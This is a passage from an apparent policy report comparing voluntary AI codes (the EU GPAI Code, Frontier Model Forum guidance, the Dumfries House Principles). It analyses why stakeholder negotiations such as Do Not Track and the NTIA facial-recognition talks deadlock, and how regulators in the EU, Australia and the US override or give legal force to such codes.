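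Companies writing alone can also do things that a large open process can't. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

Industry can write a code without having the final say over it. In Australia, trade associations wrote online-safety codes that a regulator could refuse to register. No regulator has that power over the Forum's guidance.

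### Drafting led by non-profits

The Partnership on AI shows that civil-society drafting can be hard to separate from industry drafting. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and its members now include companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups. In 2023 it published a framework on synthetic media, which is images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. Early supporters included OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the BBC and WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video.

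The framework assigns different responsibilities to those who build the tools, those who create content with them and those who distribute it. It also separates disclosure that an audience can see, such as a label, from disclosure carried in the file, such as a watermark or a record of origin. Drafters can be this specific more easily when they cover one kind of output rather than every risk from a frontier model. Companies still choose the method. Supporters write case studies on how they have applied the framework, and the Partnership publishes them. These give readers more to examine than an endorsement alone, although a company is unlikely to volunteer its worst failure.

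The companies involved in the Dumfries House Principles were far more powerful, and much less was disclosed about the drafting. King Charles III convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, D'Cruz (2026) says that representatives of civil society, the technology sector and government attended. Confidential talks followed, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles at a Buckingham Palace reception. The participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

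Published accounts differ on who wrote the text. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the foundation as the facilitator of the discussions from which the principles evolved. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the foundation drafted them. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) names the foundation as the author in one passage and says in another that the companies helped draft them. These accounts could all be true, but they don't establish whether a company's lawyer wrote any given sentence or merely didn't object to it.

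It is equally unclear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's announcement mentions no signatures. It says that participants came from these companies, and quotes George Osborne of OpenAI welcoming the result. Sending participants and praising the result is weaker than signing a commitment.

Confidential talks may have made agreement easier, because executives can compromise more comfortably when rivals and reporters aren't watching. The King said he had heard of robust debate and some disagreement, along with a willingness to listen. The talks also took only eleven weeks. But there are no public drafts of the principles, so outsiders can't see what the drafters proposed and then removed, as they can with the GPAI Code.

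Most of the ten headings are hard to disagree with, such as that AI should serve people and the environment, that those with power over it should be accountable, and that it should expand education and fulfilling work. The text beneath them is more detailed. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles to head off* quotes a passage on "potential existential risks" that developers must address. Thesis9, citing a Politico report, describes a passage under which people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security.

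The strongest passage concerns absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating systems and attacks on critical systems. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that these limits will need an international agreement and that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account. The world probably does need both, but the passage leaves the hardest step to governments, and a company can endorse it without changing anything it does now.

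The Ditchley Foundation acknowledges that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies follow them. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said engineers now had to put them into practice, which includes settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The principles are not a code of practice, and much of the work of drafting one remains. Some of the same companies have accepted firmer terms elsewhere. LaCasse reports that developers agreed with a White House task force to set up internal safety teams and partnerships for outside evaluation by 31 December 2026, although nobody has said what happens to a company that misses the date.

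### Four commitments compared

| Text | Commitment | How precise it is | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code | Use web crawlers that obey robots.txt | Names the action and the protocol | A website's owner, from the site's access records |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Set thresholds for severe risk | Says that a threshold should exist, but not where | Anyone can see whether a published framework has one; few can judge whether it is safe |
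| Synthetic media framework | Make AI-generated media identifiable | Describes kinds of disclosure, but leaves the choice to the company | Researchers, by examining files and trying to strip out the marks |
| Dumfries House Principles | Share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" | Leaves "proportionate" and "foreseeable" open | Nobody, until people agree what those words require |

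The wording in the last row comes from The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), which says the wording applies to both developers and deployers. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital. The developer can claim to follow the principle while arguing that its share of the responsibility is small because it blocked most such requests. The hospital can also claim to follow it while arguing that the developer's share is large because the developer knew some would get through.

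A different choice of examples would narrow the gap. The Dumfries passage on human appeals is easier to check, since a patient refused treatment by an AI system can find out whether anyone will hear an appeal. But that duty would fall mainly on hospitals, courts and schools that use AI, and only indirectly on the companies that build frontier models. Some clauses in the GPAI Code are also much vaguer than the one on crawlers. A provider that publishes nothing about a model can say that publication wasn't necessary to assess or mitigate a systemic risk, and an outsider without the documents would struggle to prove otherwise.

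The independence of the GPAI drafters is only part of the reason for the difference. They were also writing for a regulator that would later have to decide whether a company had complied, whereas no one would enforce the text written at Dumfries House. Company lawyers working under the AI Act might also have written a fairly precise code, though perhaps a less demanding one.

The crawler rule also owes much of its precision to people who had no part in the Code. Web engineers devised robots.txt in 1994, and website owners and crawler operators had used it for thirty years by the time the chairs began work. The chairs only had to refer to it, but they had no comparable protocol for measuring whether a model might escape human control.

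## How negotiations deadlock

The GPAI chairs could publish a text that some participants opposed. Many multi-stakeholder processes give nobody that power, and these can run for years without producing a text, or produce one after half the participants have left.

Negotiations deadlock when there is no text that every party whose consent is required prefers to what would happen if the talks failed. That fallback could be no rule, the existing law, or a rule written by an authority. Deadlock therefore depends on who can block a text and what each of them expects to get without one.

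### Who can block a text

A requirement for unanimity gives every participant a veto, so in a process open to everyone, anyone can get one by joining. The requirement stops a majority from overriding a small group, but it also gives an advantage to whoever cares least about reaching an agreement.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, uses rough consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. The chair can decide that the group has dealt with an objection even if the person who raised it is still unhappy. Participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion without counting votes. No individual can veto a proposal, but a large enough bloc can, and the chair judges how large it must be. This suits engineering, where people can test objections such as a claim that a protocol will lose data. It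 is less suited to questions that no test can settle, such as whether a company should ask permission before scanning someone's face.

If the chair alone decides the text, no participant can veto it, though companies can still refuse to sign a voluntary code. A campaign group can only withhold its endorsement, which doesn't matter unless the companies or the government want it.

Organisers often leave unclear how they will decide whether participants have reached agreement. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, began planning talks on privacy codes in 2012. In *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct* (2012), it promised a consensus-driven process, conceded that consensus has no single definition, and asked the public how other bodies had defined it. Berin Szoka, president of the think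 tank TechFreedom, warned of "failure by design" unless officials settled matters such as how participants would vote.

### Deadlock as bargaining

A party that rejects a reasonable-looking text may simply expect to do better without it. In an invented example, a code's strictness runs from 0 to 10. Each point costs developers 1, and signing brings them a benefit of 3, perhaps in public trust. Civil-society groups value each point at 1. Call the strictness of the law that developers expect after a failure D, and the strictness that the groups expect G. Then:

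*developers accept a text if its strictness is at most D + 3*

*groups accept a text if its strictness is at least G*

If developers expect no law, D is 0 and they accept a code with a strictness of at most 3. If the groups expect a law of strictness 4, they reject any code below 4, so no text is acceptable to both sides.

Now suppose both sides know that if negotiations fail, there is a 0.75 probability of a rule of strictness 6 and a 0.25 probability of no rule. The expected strictness is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5. Developers accept anything up to 7.5 and the groups accept 4.5 or higher, so agreement is possible. The table adds two variations.

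| What the sides expect | Developers accept up to | Groups accept from | Texts both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers expect no law; groups expect a law of 4 | 3 | 4 | None |
| Both expect 4.5 on average | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| Both expect no law | 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Both expect 4.5, but groups think companies will keep only half of what they sign | 7.5 | 9 | None |

In the third row, two sides that both expect nothing can also agree, though on a weak text, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the second row. Agreement is possible whenever G exceeds D by no more than 3, however high or low they are. A credible threat of law helps by bringing the two expectations together, and it makes the resulting text stricter.

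The example assumes that strictness is the only thing in dispute, that all developers have the same costs, and that the groups act as one. It also assumes that both sides judge a gamble by its average outcome, that no law follows a signed code, and that both sides expect companies to obey the code, except in the last row. If every participant had a veto, the most reluctant developer and the most demanding group would set the limits, and the range would usually shrink.

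The example also assumes that the talks end. If they can go on indefinitely, developers weigh any text against another year of free discussion, and they again accept no more than 3. The groups might then do better to end the talks themselves, because the law would come only if the talks failed.

### Do Not Track

In September 2011 a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, first met to standardise Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user's activity. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, reconstructed the talks from interviews with participants. By March 2014 the group had held 105 teleconferences, and its membership list had 99 people from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts. Advertising firms, browser makers, privacy advocates and academics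 took part.

W3C's rules called for consensus short of unanimity, with majority votes as a last resort. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher in the group, told Tene and Hughes that the rule used in practice depended on when you asked and whom you asked. Early on, he said, the chairs wanted agreement from companies that tracked users, browser makers, and user advocates, which gave each bloc a veto. Mayer also thought the advertising groups sent as many people as they could to block agreements they disliked, rather than to pass anything.

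The fallback was weak if the Do Not Track talks failed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had said in 2010 that either legislation or robust self-regulation could deliver Do Not Track, but no such law existed, so companies could go on tracking people while the talks continued. Tene and Hughes conclude that the companies lost nothing by stalling.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that its browser, Internet Explorer, would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed described this as a disaster for the talks. Advertisers had been willing to discuss a setting that users had to find and switch on, because most people never change a default. Suppose one user in ten would have switched it on. If a browser with half the market sends the signal automatically, the share of users sending it rises to 55%, and the same text costs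 advertisers more than five times as much. If costs rose by that much in the invented example, developers who expect no law would accept a strictness of about 0.5 instead of 3.

Negotiations broke down in July 2013, when the group rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade bodies, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013). The proposal would have limited how companies kept the specific web addresses a user visited, but let them continue collecting and using presumed interests, such as travel. The Alliance withdrew on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reported that some of the Alliance's member associations stayed.

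The Alliance also accused Peter Swire, a co-chair until August, of discarding W3C procedure. In an email thread that Hobaugh (2013) forwarded to the group's list, Swire replied that his actions were "the most convenient excuse" for the Alliance to leave. Whoever was right, a more forceful chair could not have made advertisers honour the signal.

The following year the Alliance asked W3C to stop the work altogether, according to Associations Now (2014). The group continued until 17 January 2019, according to the page for W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. An email from Seltzer, of W3C, quotes draft wording for the final note that attributed the closure to too few members being willing to implement the standard. Legislators later achieved some of what the talks had not, with seven state privacy laws requiring organisations to honour opt-out requests, according to an undated Future of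 Privacy Forum post.

Mayer's recollections partly support the bargaining account. He said that advocates suddenly made concessions when Microsoft's default threatened the talks, and that the advertising side hinted at concessions when browser companies seemed ready to restrict tracking by technical means. In both cases, events outside the talks had changed what one side could expect if they failed. Browser makers were a more immediate threat to the advertisers than Congress was, because they could act without anyone's consent.

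### Facial recognition

The NTIA opened talks on commercial facial recognition in February 2014. The goal, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, was a voluntary but enforceable code based on the White House's proposed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Companies and trade associations negotiated with privacy and consumer groups in about a dozen meetings over 16 months, according to the law firm Mintz (2015). Decisions required consensus, and the agency had promised not to substitute its judgment for the participants', so nobody could resolve a deadlock.

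No federal regulation would follow if the talks failed. The Intercept (2015) reported that Illinois and Texas, home to about one in eight Americans, already had laws against identifying people by their faces without informed consent. Elsewhere, companies could mostly carry on as before.

Signing might even have left a company worse off. The NTIA expected the FTC to enforce public commitments, so a company that signed and then broke its commitments could face a deception case, while one that had promised nothing could not. If the benefit of signing in the example changes from 3 to minus 1, developers who expect no law will reject even a text of strictness zero. Kaminski (2016) makes the argument in general terms in *When the Default Is No Penalty*. She suggests that the NTIA talks struggled because there was so little federal privacy law, and that companies might see the process itself as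 the source of penalties.

The two sides split over consent. On 16 June 2015 nine privacy advocates withdrew, saying in a joint statement that industry had been unable to agree on a single concrete situation in which companies should need a person's permission (published by EFF, a digital-rights group, 2015). Their test case was someone walking down a public street while a company they had never heard of identified them by name. An industry group replied that consensus was still possible on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing with outsiders (AFP, *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech*, 2015).

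Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy lawyer who signed the statement, told Computerworld that most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it. He thought their trade associations had taken a weaker position than the companies themselves. If so, the bargaining account is incomplete, because a consent rule would have changed little for those companies and its immediate effect on them can't explain the refusal. But a trade association may speak for its most reluctant member, or protect options that its members haven't used yet. Grant (2015) took the second view for the Consumer Federation of America in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, arguing that companies had no incentive to accept limits on "current or future business practices". Bedoya and Grant were both parties to the dispute, so neither is a neutral source on the other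 side's motives.

The remaining participants kept meeting, and in June 2016 what the NTIA calls "a group of stakeholders" reached consensus. The resulting *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* is a set of general guidelines rather than an enforceable code. It encourages companies to publish their policies, post notices and let people control some sharing with outsiders, and it asks for reasonable security. These are the four subjects on which industry had said a year earlier that agreement was possible. The document doesn't ask for consent before a company scans a face, and it exempts systems for catching shoplifters. The walkout changed who supported the text, but there is little sign that it affected what industry would accept.

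### The British copyright talks

The British talks on copyright and AI failed even though the government had threatened to legislate. In March 2023 the government asked its Intellectual Property Office to produce a code with rightsholders and AI developers by that summer. Developers that signed could expect reasonable licences from rightsholders, and ministers said that legislation might follow if the parties did not agree. The office convened a working group but did not impose a text. In February 2024 the government announced, in its response to its AI white paper consultation, that the group would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code.

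The main dispute was whether developers needed permission, and had to pay, to train models on protected work. British law's exception for computer analysis of copyrighted material covered only non-commercial research, which favoured the rightsholders. But ministers had proposed extending it to commercial use in 2022, and although they dropped the plan after protests, developers could reasonably hope that it would return.

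It was therefore unclear which side would benefit from the threatened legislation. Rightsholders could expect a law that confirmed their position, and developers could expect one that removed the need for permission. This resembles the first row of the table, where the sides deadlock because each expects a different outcome if talks fail. These expectations are an inference from the sides' public positions, since the group negotiated in private.

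In December 2024 a new government consulted on an exception that would let developers train on protected works unless the rightsholder opted out. Rightsholders strongly opposed it, but it was closer to what developers wanted than the law in force during the talks. A developer that had refused to concede much in 2023 therefore had some reason to think it had correctly judged what would happen without an agreement.

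### Distrust, vague mandates and delay

Besides expected fallbacks, a poor mandate may also help explain why the Do Not Track group deadlocked. At a workshop before the talks began, participants hummed to show which of three ways to define tracking they preferred, and they split fairly evenly. More than two years later, the group still had no settled definition. Its members also disagreed about technical facts, such as whether replacing a user's identifier with a scrambled code was enough to separate the data from a real person. Tene and Hughes, citing Nick Doty and Deirdre Mulligan, add that lawyers and lobbyists gradually took over from the engineers.

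A clearer mandate would have saved time, but it probably wouldn't have produced a deal. The NTIA's earlier talks on mobile apps had the same undefined consensus rule and still produced a code. In the facial-recognition talks, both sides understood the question about consent but disagreed on the answer.

Distrust damaged the Do Not Track talks. One participant said of Microsoft's decision that "there was no trust left". The last row of the table shows how distrust can cause deadlock even when both sides expect the same law, because groups that expect companies to keep half their promises ask for twice as much on paper. But distrust is hard to separate from a weak fallback, because a company that loses nothing when talks fail has less reason to earn trust.

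The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff argued that delay was the industry's goal, since companies could keep tracking users until the group finished. This fits the first two years of Do Not Track well but the Alliance's departure less well, because a party that gains from endless talks should stay in them. Perhaps the Alliance no longer thought delay was safe once the group rejected its text. Tene and Hughes also doubt that the industry had a single goal. Some companies told them they worried less about privacy advocates than about rivals using the standard to gain an advantage.

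The bargaining account is hard to test because nobody recorded what the parties expected while they were negotiating, so it is easy to attribute expectations to them afterwards that make any failure look rational. A fairer test would be to ask participants confidentially, before the talks, how likely they think a law is and how strict they expect it to be. All three cases here are also failures, or close to it, so they can't show how often talks with a weak fallback succeed.

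### When to walk out

Suppose companies are about to adopt a weak code of strictness 2, with or without the support of civil-society groups. Legislators might later replace it with a law of strictness 6. The chance of that law is 40% if the groups walk out, but 20% if they endorse the code, because legislators would then think the problem was solved.

- Endorse: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8
- Walk out: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6

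The groups do better here by walking out, even though they prefer the code to no rule. They get the code either way, so their choice depends on how their endorsement affects the law. Staying would be better only if it let them raise the code above 3. If legislators ignored endorsements, the groups would lose nothing by staying, and even a small improvement to the text would justify it.

The privacy groups that left the facial recognition talks reasoned in roughly this way. In a joint statement in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), they wrote that the final text's only merit was that it helped make the case for legislation. Congress had still passed no general law on commercial facial recognition by the end of the decade. But the groups gave up little by leaving, because the text mostly encouraged companies to think about the problem.

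The nine consumer groups also left together, so Bedoya could say that talks without any active consumer groups were no longer multi-stakeholder. A single group's departure would have had less effect, because the organiser could have pointed to the eight that stayed.

Participants can also stay in the talks without endorsing the code. In the earlier talks on mobile apps, the Consumer Federation of America stayed to the end and then abstained, as Next TV's *CFA Abstains from Voting on Mobile App Privacy Code* reported. Grant objected that the disclosures in that code could mislead people into thinking companies shared their data less widely than they did. Abstaining let her organisation argue over the wording until it was final without endorsing the result. But it is a weaker signal than a walkout, and companies can still advertise that consumer groups took part.

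Leaving makes the least sense for a group when the text will take effect anyway and the drafters are still open to persuasion. A charity that had walked out of the GPAI talks in early 2025 could not have stopped the Code and would have lost its chance to comment on the third draft.

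## When a public authority overrides or replaces the process

When the American talks on facial recognition stalled, the NTIA left the participants to settle the matter themselves, as it had promised. Other authorities can step in, and they do so in four ways:

- threatening a rule of their own during the talks, to speed them up
- rejecting a finished code
- replacing a missing or rejected code with their own rule
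- departing from a text on which the participants agreed

A threat to override a code isn't yet an override, and if it works, the authority never has to write anything. Rejecting a code leaves a gap until another code or a rule takes its place. To replace a code, an authority needs the time and knowledge to write a rule. Departing from an agreed text probably does the most harm to later talks, because participants who made concessions to reach the agreement see that it didn't hold.

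### The EU's power to write common rules

Under Article 56(9) of the AI Act, the Commission could set "common rules" for meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the drafters could not finish the GPAI Code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate. It would do so through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law, after a vote by representatives of the member states.

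Common rules would have applied to every provider, including any that refused to sign the code. But the Commission did not have to write any. Without common rules, the Act's duties would still have applied from 2 August, and each provider would have had to show the Commission its own way of meeting them.

The Code came out 23 days before the August deadline. The authorities then accepted it as adequate, so the Commission never used its power to impose rules instead. It is hard to say how much the threat of those rules contributed. The chairs could finish the text without anyone's consent, so the threat mattered mainly to companies deciding whether to accept the Code. Even for them it was not immediate, because the Commission would have needed time to draft the rules and win the vote.

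The power in Article 56(9) survived the changes that EU legislators made to the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, removed a different power, which let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU (Recital 41). That power was in Article 56(6), which the amending law replaces while leaving paragraph 9 unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, still contains paragraph 9 in full.

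The recital also names Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, under which the Commission likewise keeps the power to set common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Legislators therefore left the Commission able to replace an inadequate code when they removed its power to make a good one apply generally.

It is less clear whether the Commission could still use Article 56(9) against the GPAI Code. The date of 2 August 2025 comes at the start of the sentence and could apply to both an unfinished code and an inadequate one, in which case the power has lapsed. It could also apply only to an unfinished code, so that the Commission could act whenever it found the existing one inadequate. The second reading seems more sensible, because the Commission must keep evaluating codes under the amended paragraph 6, and this would achieve little if it could not act on a bad result. But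 Article 50(7) gives some support to the first reading, because it contains no date and so shows that legislators knew how to write an open-ended power.

### Australia's codes and standards

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets the country's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reject and replace an industry code as part of the ordinary procedure. The Commissioner asks trade associations to write a code for their part of the industry, and can register it only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. Companies must follow a registered code. If the Commissioner refuses to register a code, it can write a mandatory industry standard after consulting the public.

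eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) describes how this worked for one of the first codes, on apps, websites and file storage. In April 2022 eSafety asked six associations to write it. It was to deal with the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. The associations submitted a draft in November. In February 2023 eSafety told them what it thought was missing, and they sent in their final version on 31 March. Two months later eSafety refused to register it.

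The six associations had written eight codes. Communications Alliance (2023), one of them, reported that eSafety accepted five, including those for social media and app stores. eSafety rejected two, one on apps, websites and storage and the other on messaging, dating and online games, and postponed its decision on the code for search engines.

eSafety objected that the storage code did not require file and photo storage services to look for known child sexual abuse or pro-terror material, or to invest in ways to disrupt new material. It also objected that a service did not have to enforce its own policies against such content if it considered itself unable to review files.

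The associations had already turned down the first of these requests, citing privacy and the differences between services. eSafety answered that companies could use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images that specialist organisations have already verified. The tool does not review the content itself. The associations had therefore refused, on behalf of the whole industry, a measure that some of the main storage services covered were already using. Bedoya had made much the same complaint about the facial-recognition talks.

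eSafety's third objection is also relevant to codes for frontier AI. It feared that services would judge what they could do by their existing set-up, and would not make design changes that were technically feasible. A duty that depends on a company's current abilities gives it little reason to improve them. For example, if an AI developer has to report misuse only when its monitoring happens to detect some, it can reduce its duties by monitoring less.

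Replacing the two codes was slow. When the five registered codes took effect in December 2023, eSafety was still consulting on draft standards for the services without a code, according to Medianet (2023). The rejection left messaging and storage services without a code or a standard for more than six months. eSafety has since registered both standards. According to eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content*, they also cover some generative AI services, which may include apps that produce pornography or "nudify" photographs without effective controls.

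An authority that overrules an industry's codes as too weak still has to answer people who had no part in writing them and think its own standards go too far. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, warned in *What are the RES DIS codes and why do they matter* that the planned standards would make companies scan emails, photos and cloud storage, with fines of up to A$700,000 a day for those that refused.

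The search-engine code is better evidence that the procedure can improve a text. In AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner rejects registration of two online safety codes*, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she was giving the industry a chance to deal with the risks of generative AI. The industry revised the code, and eSafety registered it in September 2023 without having to write anything itself.

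eSafety used the same method in a second round of codes, on protecting children from pornography and other unsuitable material. It registered three of them first, and eSafety said it had asked for further commitments on the rest. It registered those in September 2025, and they extend to AI companion chatbots.

### Negotiated rules in the United States

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 sets out how a US federal agency can negotiate a proposed rule with the people it will affect. The agency convenes a committee and sits on it as one of the parties. The committee looks for consensus, which means unanimity unless the members agree on another definition. The agency then publishes the proposal for public comment and makes the final decision itself. Most agencies can choose whether to negotiate, but another law requires the Education Department to do so for rules on federal student aid.

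Consensus in the U.S. Department of Education's negotiated rulemaking requires every negotiator to agree. In a transcript of one session, *2025 Negotiated Rulemaking* (2025), the facilitator tells negotiators that they may withhold consensus if an agreement isn't feasible for the people they represent. If they all agree, the department must propose their text, except in limited circumstances. If they don't, the department can write its own, according to the trade publication Higher Ed Dive.

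The department wrote its own rule in 2025 after three days of talks on Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the remaining federal student debt of people who have worked long enough for the government or certain non-profits. The department wanted to exclude employers that it found to be engaged in unlawful activities, and many negotiators worried that this would penalise borrowers. Walter reports in *Final Day of Neg Reg Concludes Without Consensus on Proposed PSLF Rules* that the department produced yet another version of the text minutes into the last session.

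The U.S. Department of Education made 15 substantive changes during the talks, according to its *US Department of Education concludes negotiated rulemaking session*. One negotiator still opposed the proposal at the end, which was enough to prevent consensus. The department published its proposed rule on 18 August and the final rule on 31 October, according to its *Negotiated Rulemaking for Higher Education 2025-2026*.

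A veto gives a negotiator much less power in this system than it did in the Do Not Track talks, because blocking the loan text only freed the department to write a rule without the committee. But the negotiator who blocked it may not have lost much. In *Negotiated Rulemaking on Public Service Loan Forgiveness Fails to Reach Consensus*, NAICU, an association of private non-profit colleges, expected the final rule to keep the changes the department had made during the talks.

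| | EU: GPAI Code | Australia: online-safety codes | United States: student-aid rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lets the authority write its own rule | No finished code by the deadline, or an inadequate one | A code without appropriate community safeguards | A single negotiator withholds consensus |
| Who else has a say | Member states, by a vote | The public, in a consultation | The public, in a consultation |
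| Has the authority used the power? | No | Yes, for two of the first eight codes | Yes, in 2025 |

### Does a threat improve the text?

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote of negotiations "in the shadow of hierarchy", where the parties know that the state could impose a result. The usual argument is that this threat improves private rules by making companies accept a stricter code, as in the earlier bargaining example.

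The threat has to clearly favour one side, and the threat in the British copyright talks did not. eSafety's threat was much clearer, because it had told the associations in February 2023 what was missing from the storage code. The associations still refused, so even a clear threat from an authority willing to carry it out does not always work.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Session 2, Day 4, Afternoon* (2025), a transcript from 6 November 2025, records an unusually open threat. A committee of negotiators was deciding which graduate degrees counted as "professional", a category whose students would be able to borrow up to $200,000 from the government, twice the limit for other graduate students. Before checking for consensus, Under Secretary Nicholas Kent listed the department's concessions on this and other subjects. He said that without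 consensus the department could reconsider all of them and return to its original list of ten programmes. He added that he was not trying to bully anyone. Four negotiators then gave a thumbs up, five held their thumbs in the middle to show they could live with the text, and none gave a thumbs down.

The threat may well have secured some of those five. It is much harder to show that the threat improved the definition, which left out nursing and many other fields. Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department finalizes rule tightening federal student lending* reports that the department largely kept the negotiated text after receiving tens of thousands of comments. Eight groups then sued. In June 2026 a judge blocked part of the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* (2026), and the department issued a temporary list that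 added nursing and dropped some theology degrees. Officials still plan to defend the original definition in court.

A threat moves a text towards what the authority wants, so it improves the text only if that is better than what the participants would have written. eSafety could point to a known harm and a widely used tool for reducing it. The Education Department was partly trying to limit lending, and people who agree about the facts can still disagree about how much the government should lend to nurses.

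Another objection is that companies have little to fear from an authority that lacks the expertise to write a workable rule, or would have to copy one from them. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse have described a similar problem in countries where weak governments most need private help but are least able to threaten anyone. eSafety largely avoided this problem because hash matching already existed. Tests for loss of control over a frontier model are much less settled, so common rules on that subject would have been harder to write.

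An authority can learn from the talks it oversees. By March 2025 the Commission could have based common rules on the third draft of the GPAI Code, so its threat to impose rules was more credible then than at the start. However, companies may share less, or resist precise wording, if they think an authority will turn the draft into law. Some companies may also fear a clumsy rule more than a good one, so a regulator with little expertise can be more threatening to them, as long as they believe it would risk the embarrassment of issuing a bad rule.

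Frequent override could also leave participants with little reason to compromise, depending on what the authority overrides. Suppose a charity gives up a demand worth 2 to it in exchange for a clause worth 3. If the authority always respects agreements, the charity gains 1. If there is a 50% chance that the authority will drop the clause but keep the charity's concession, the charity's expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5, and it should refuse. The exchange is worthwhile only if the chance that the authority keeps the clause is more than two-thirds.

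An authority that writes its own rule only after talks fail does not create this problem, because the parties still have reason to reach a deal. The Education Department's record fits that distinction fairly well. After it acted alone on loan forgiveness, three committees reached consensus, in November 2025, January 2026 and May 2026.

Negotiators in the January talks disagreed over whether a programme whose former students earn too little should lose only federal loans or all federal student aid. Community College Daily's *Washington Watch* (2026) reports that they compromised on loans in most cases and all aid in extreme ones, although many observers had expected the talks to fail. One negotiator, acting for legal-aid providers that represent borrowers, neither supported nor opposed the result.

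The May agreement, on the bodies that accredit colleges, is less encouraging. After the first week of those talks, the American Council on Education's *ED Pushes Ahead on Accreditation Overhaul Despite Negotiator Pushback* (2026) described the department as showing no sign of compromise. The committee had covered 97 pages of a 151-page draft, and most of the changes were structural rather than substantive. An agency that can write the rule without an agreement has less reason to compromise than the other parties. The department also chooses the negotiators, so their unanimity is weaker evidence of general agreement than it sounds.

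Accounts differ on how firmly that agreement bound the department. Community College Daily wrote that the department had to propose the agreed text, with defined exceptions. CHEA (2026), an association of colleges that works on accreditation, stressed that the department could still modify the language. The department published the final rule on 30 October 2026. *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, notes that parts of the rule may exceed the department's legal powers, a defect that agreement among negotiators cannot cure.

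Participants in the GPAI talks had no agreed text to protect, so a company or charity that made a concession could lose what it got in return in the next draft, even if the Commission never used Article 56(9).

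## How a voluntary code gains legal force

Nobody can fine a developer merely for breaking a promise in the GPAI Code. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations", and the AI Act's fines are for breaches of the Act. But a broken promise can still have legal consequences. A regulator can use it as evidence that a company violated a statute, and consumer authorities can treat a false promise as deception. Legislators can also require companies to follow the policies they publish, and a customer can write a promise into a contract.

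### What signing changes under the AI Act

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its duties. A provider that uses neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing a code therefore changes how a provider proves compliance, but its duties stay the same.

Under Article 56, public authorities must first assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission published its opinion on the GPAI Code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the AI Board was to make a separate assessment. The Board also found the Code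 adequate. Both assessments concern the Code's text and don't establish that any company follows it.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, if a provider signs the Code, the Commission will focus on monitoring whether it keeps to it, and may reduce a fine in light of the commitments it has carried out. A provider outside the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, and the guidelines suggest doing so by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

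These benefits apply chapter by chapter. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

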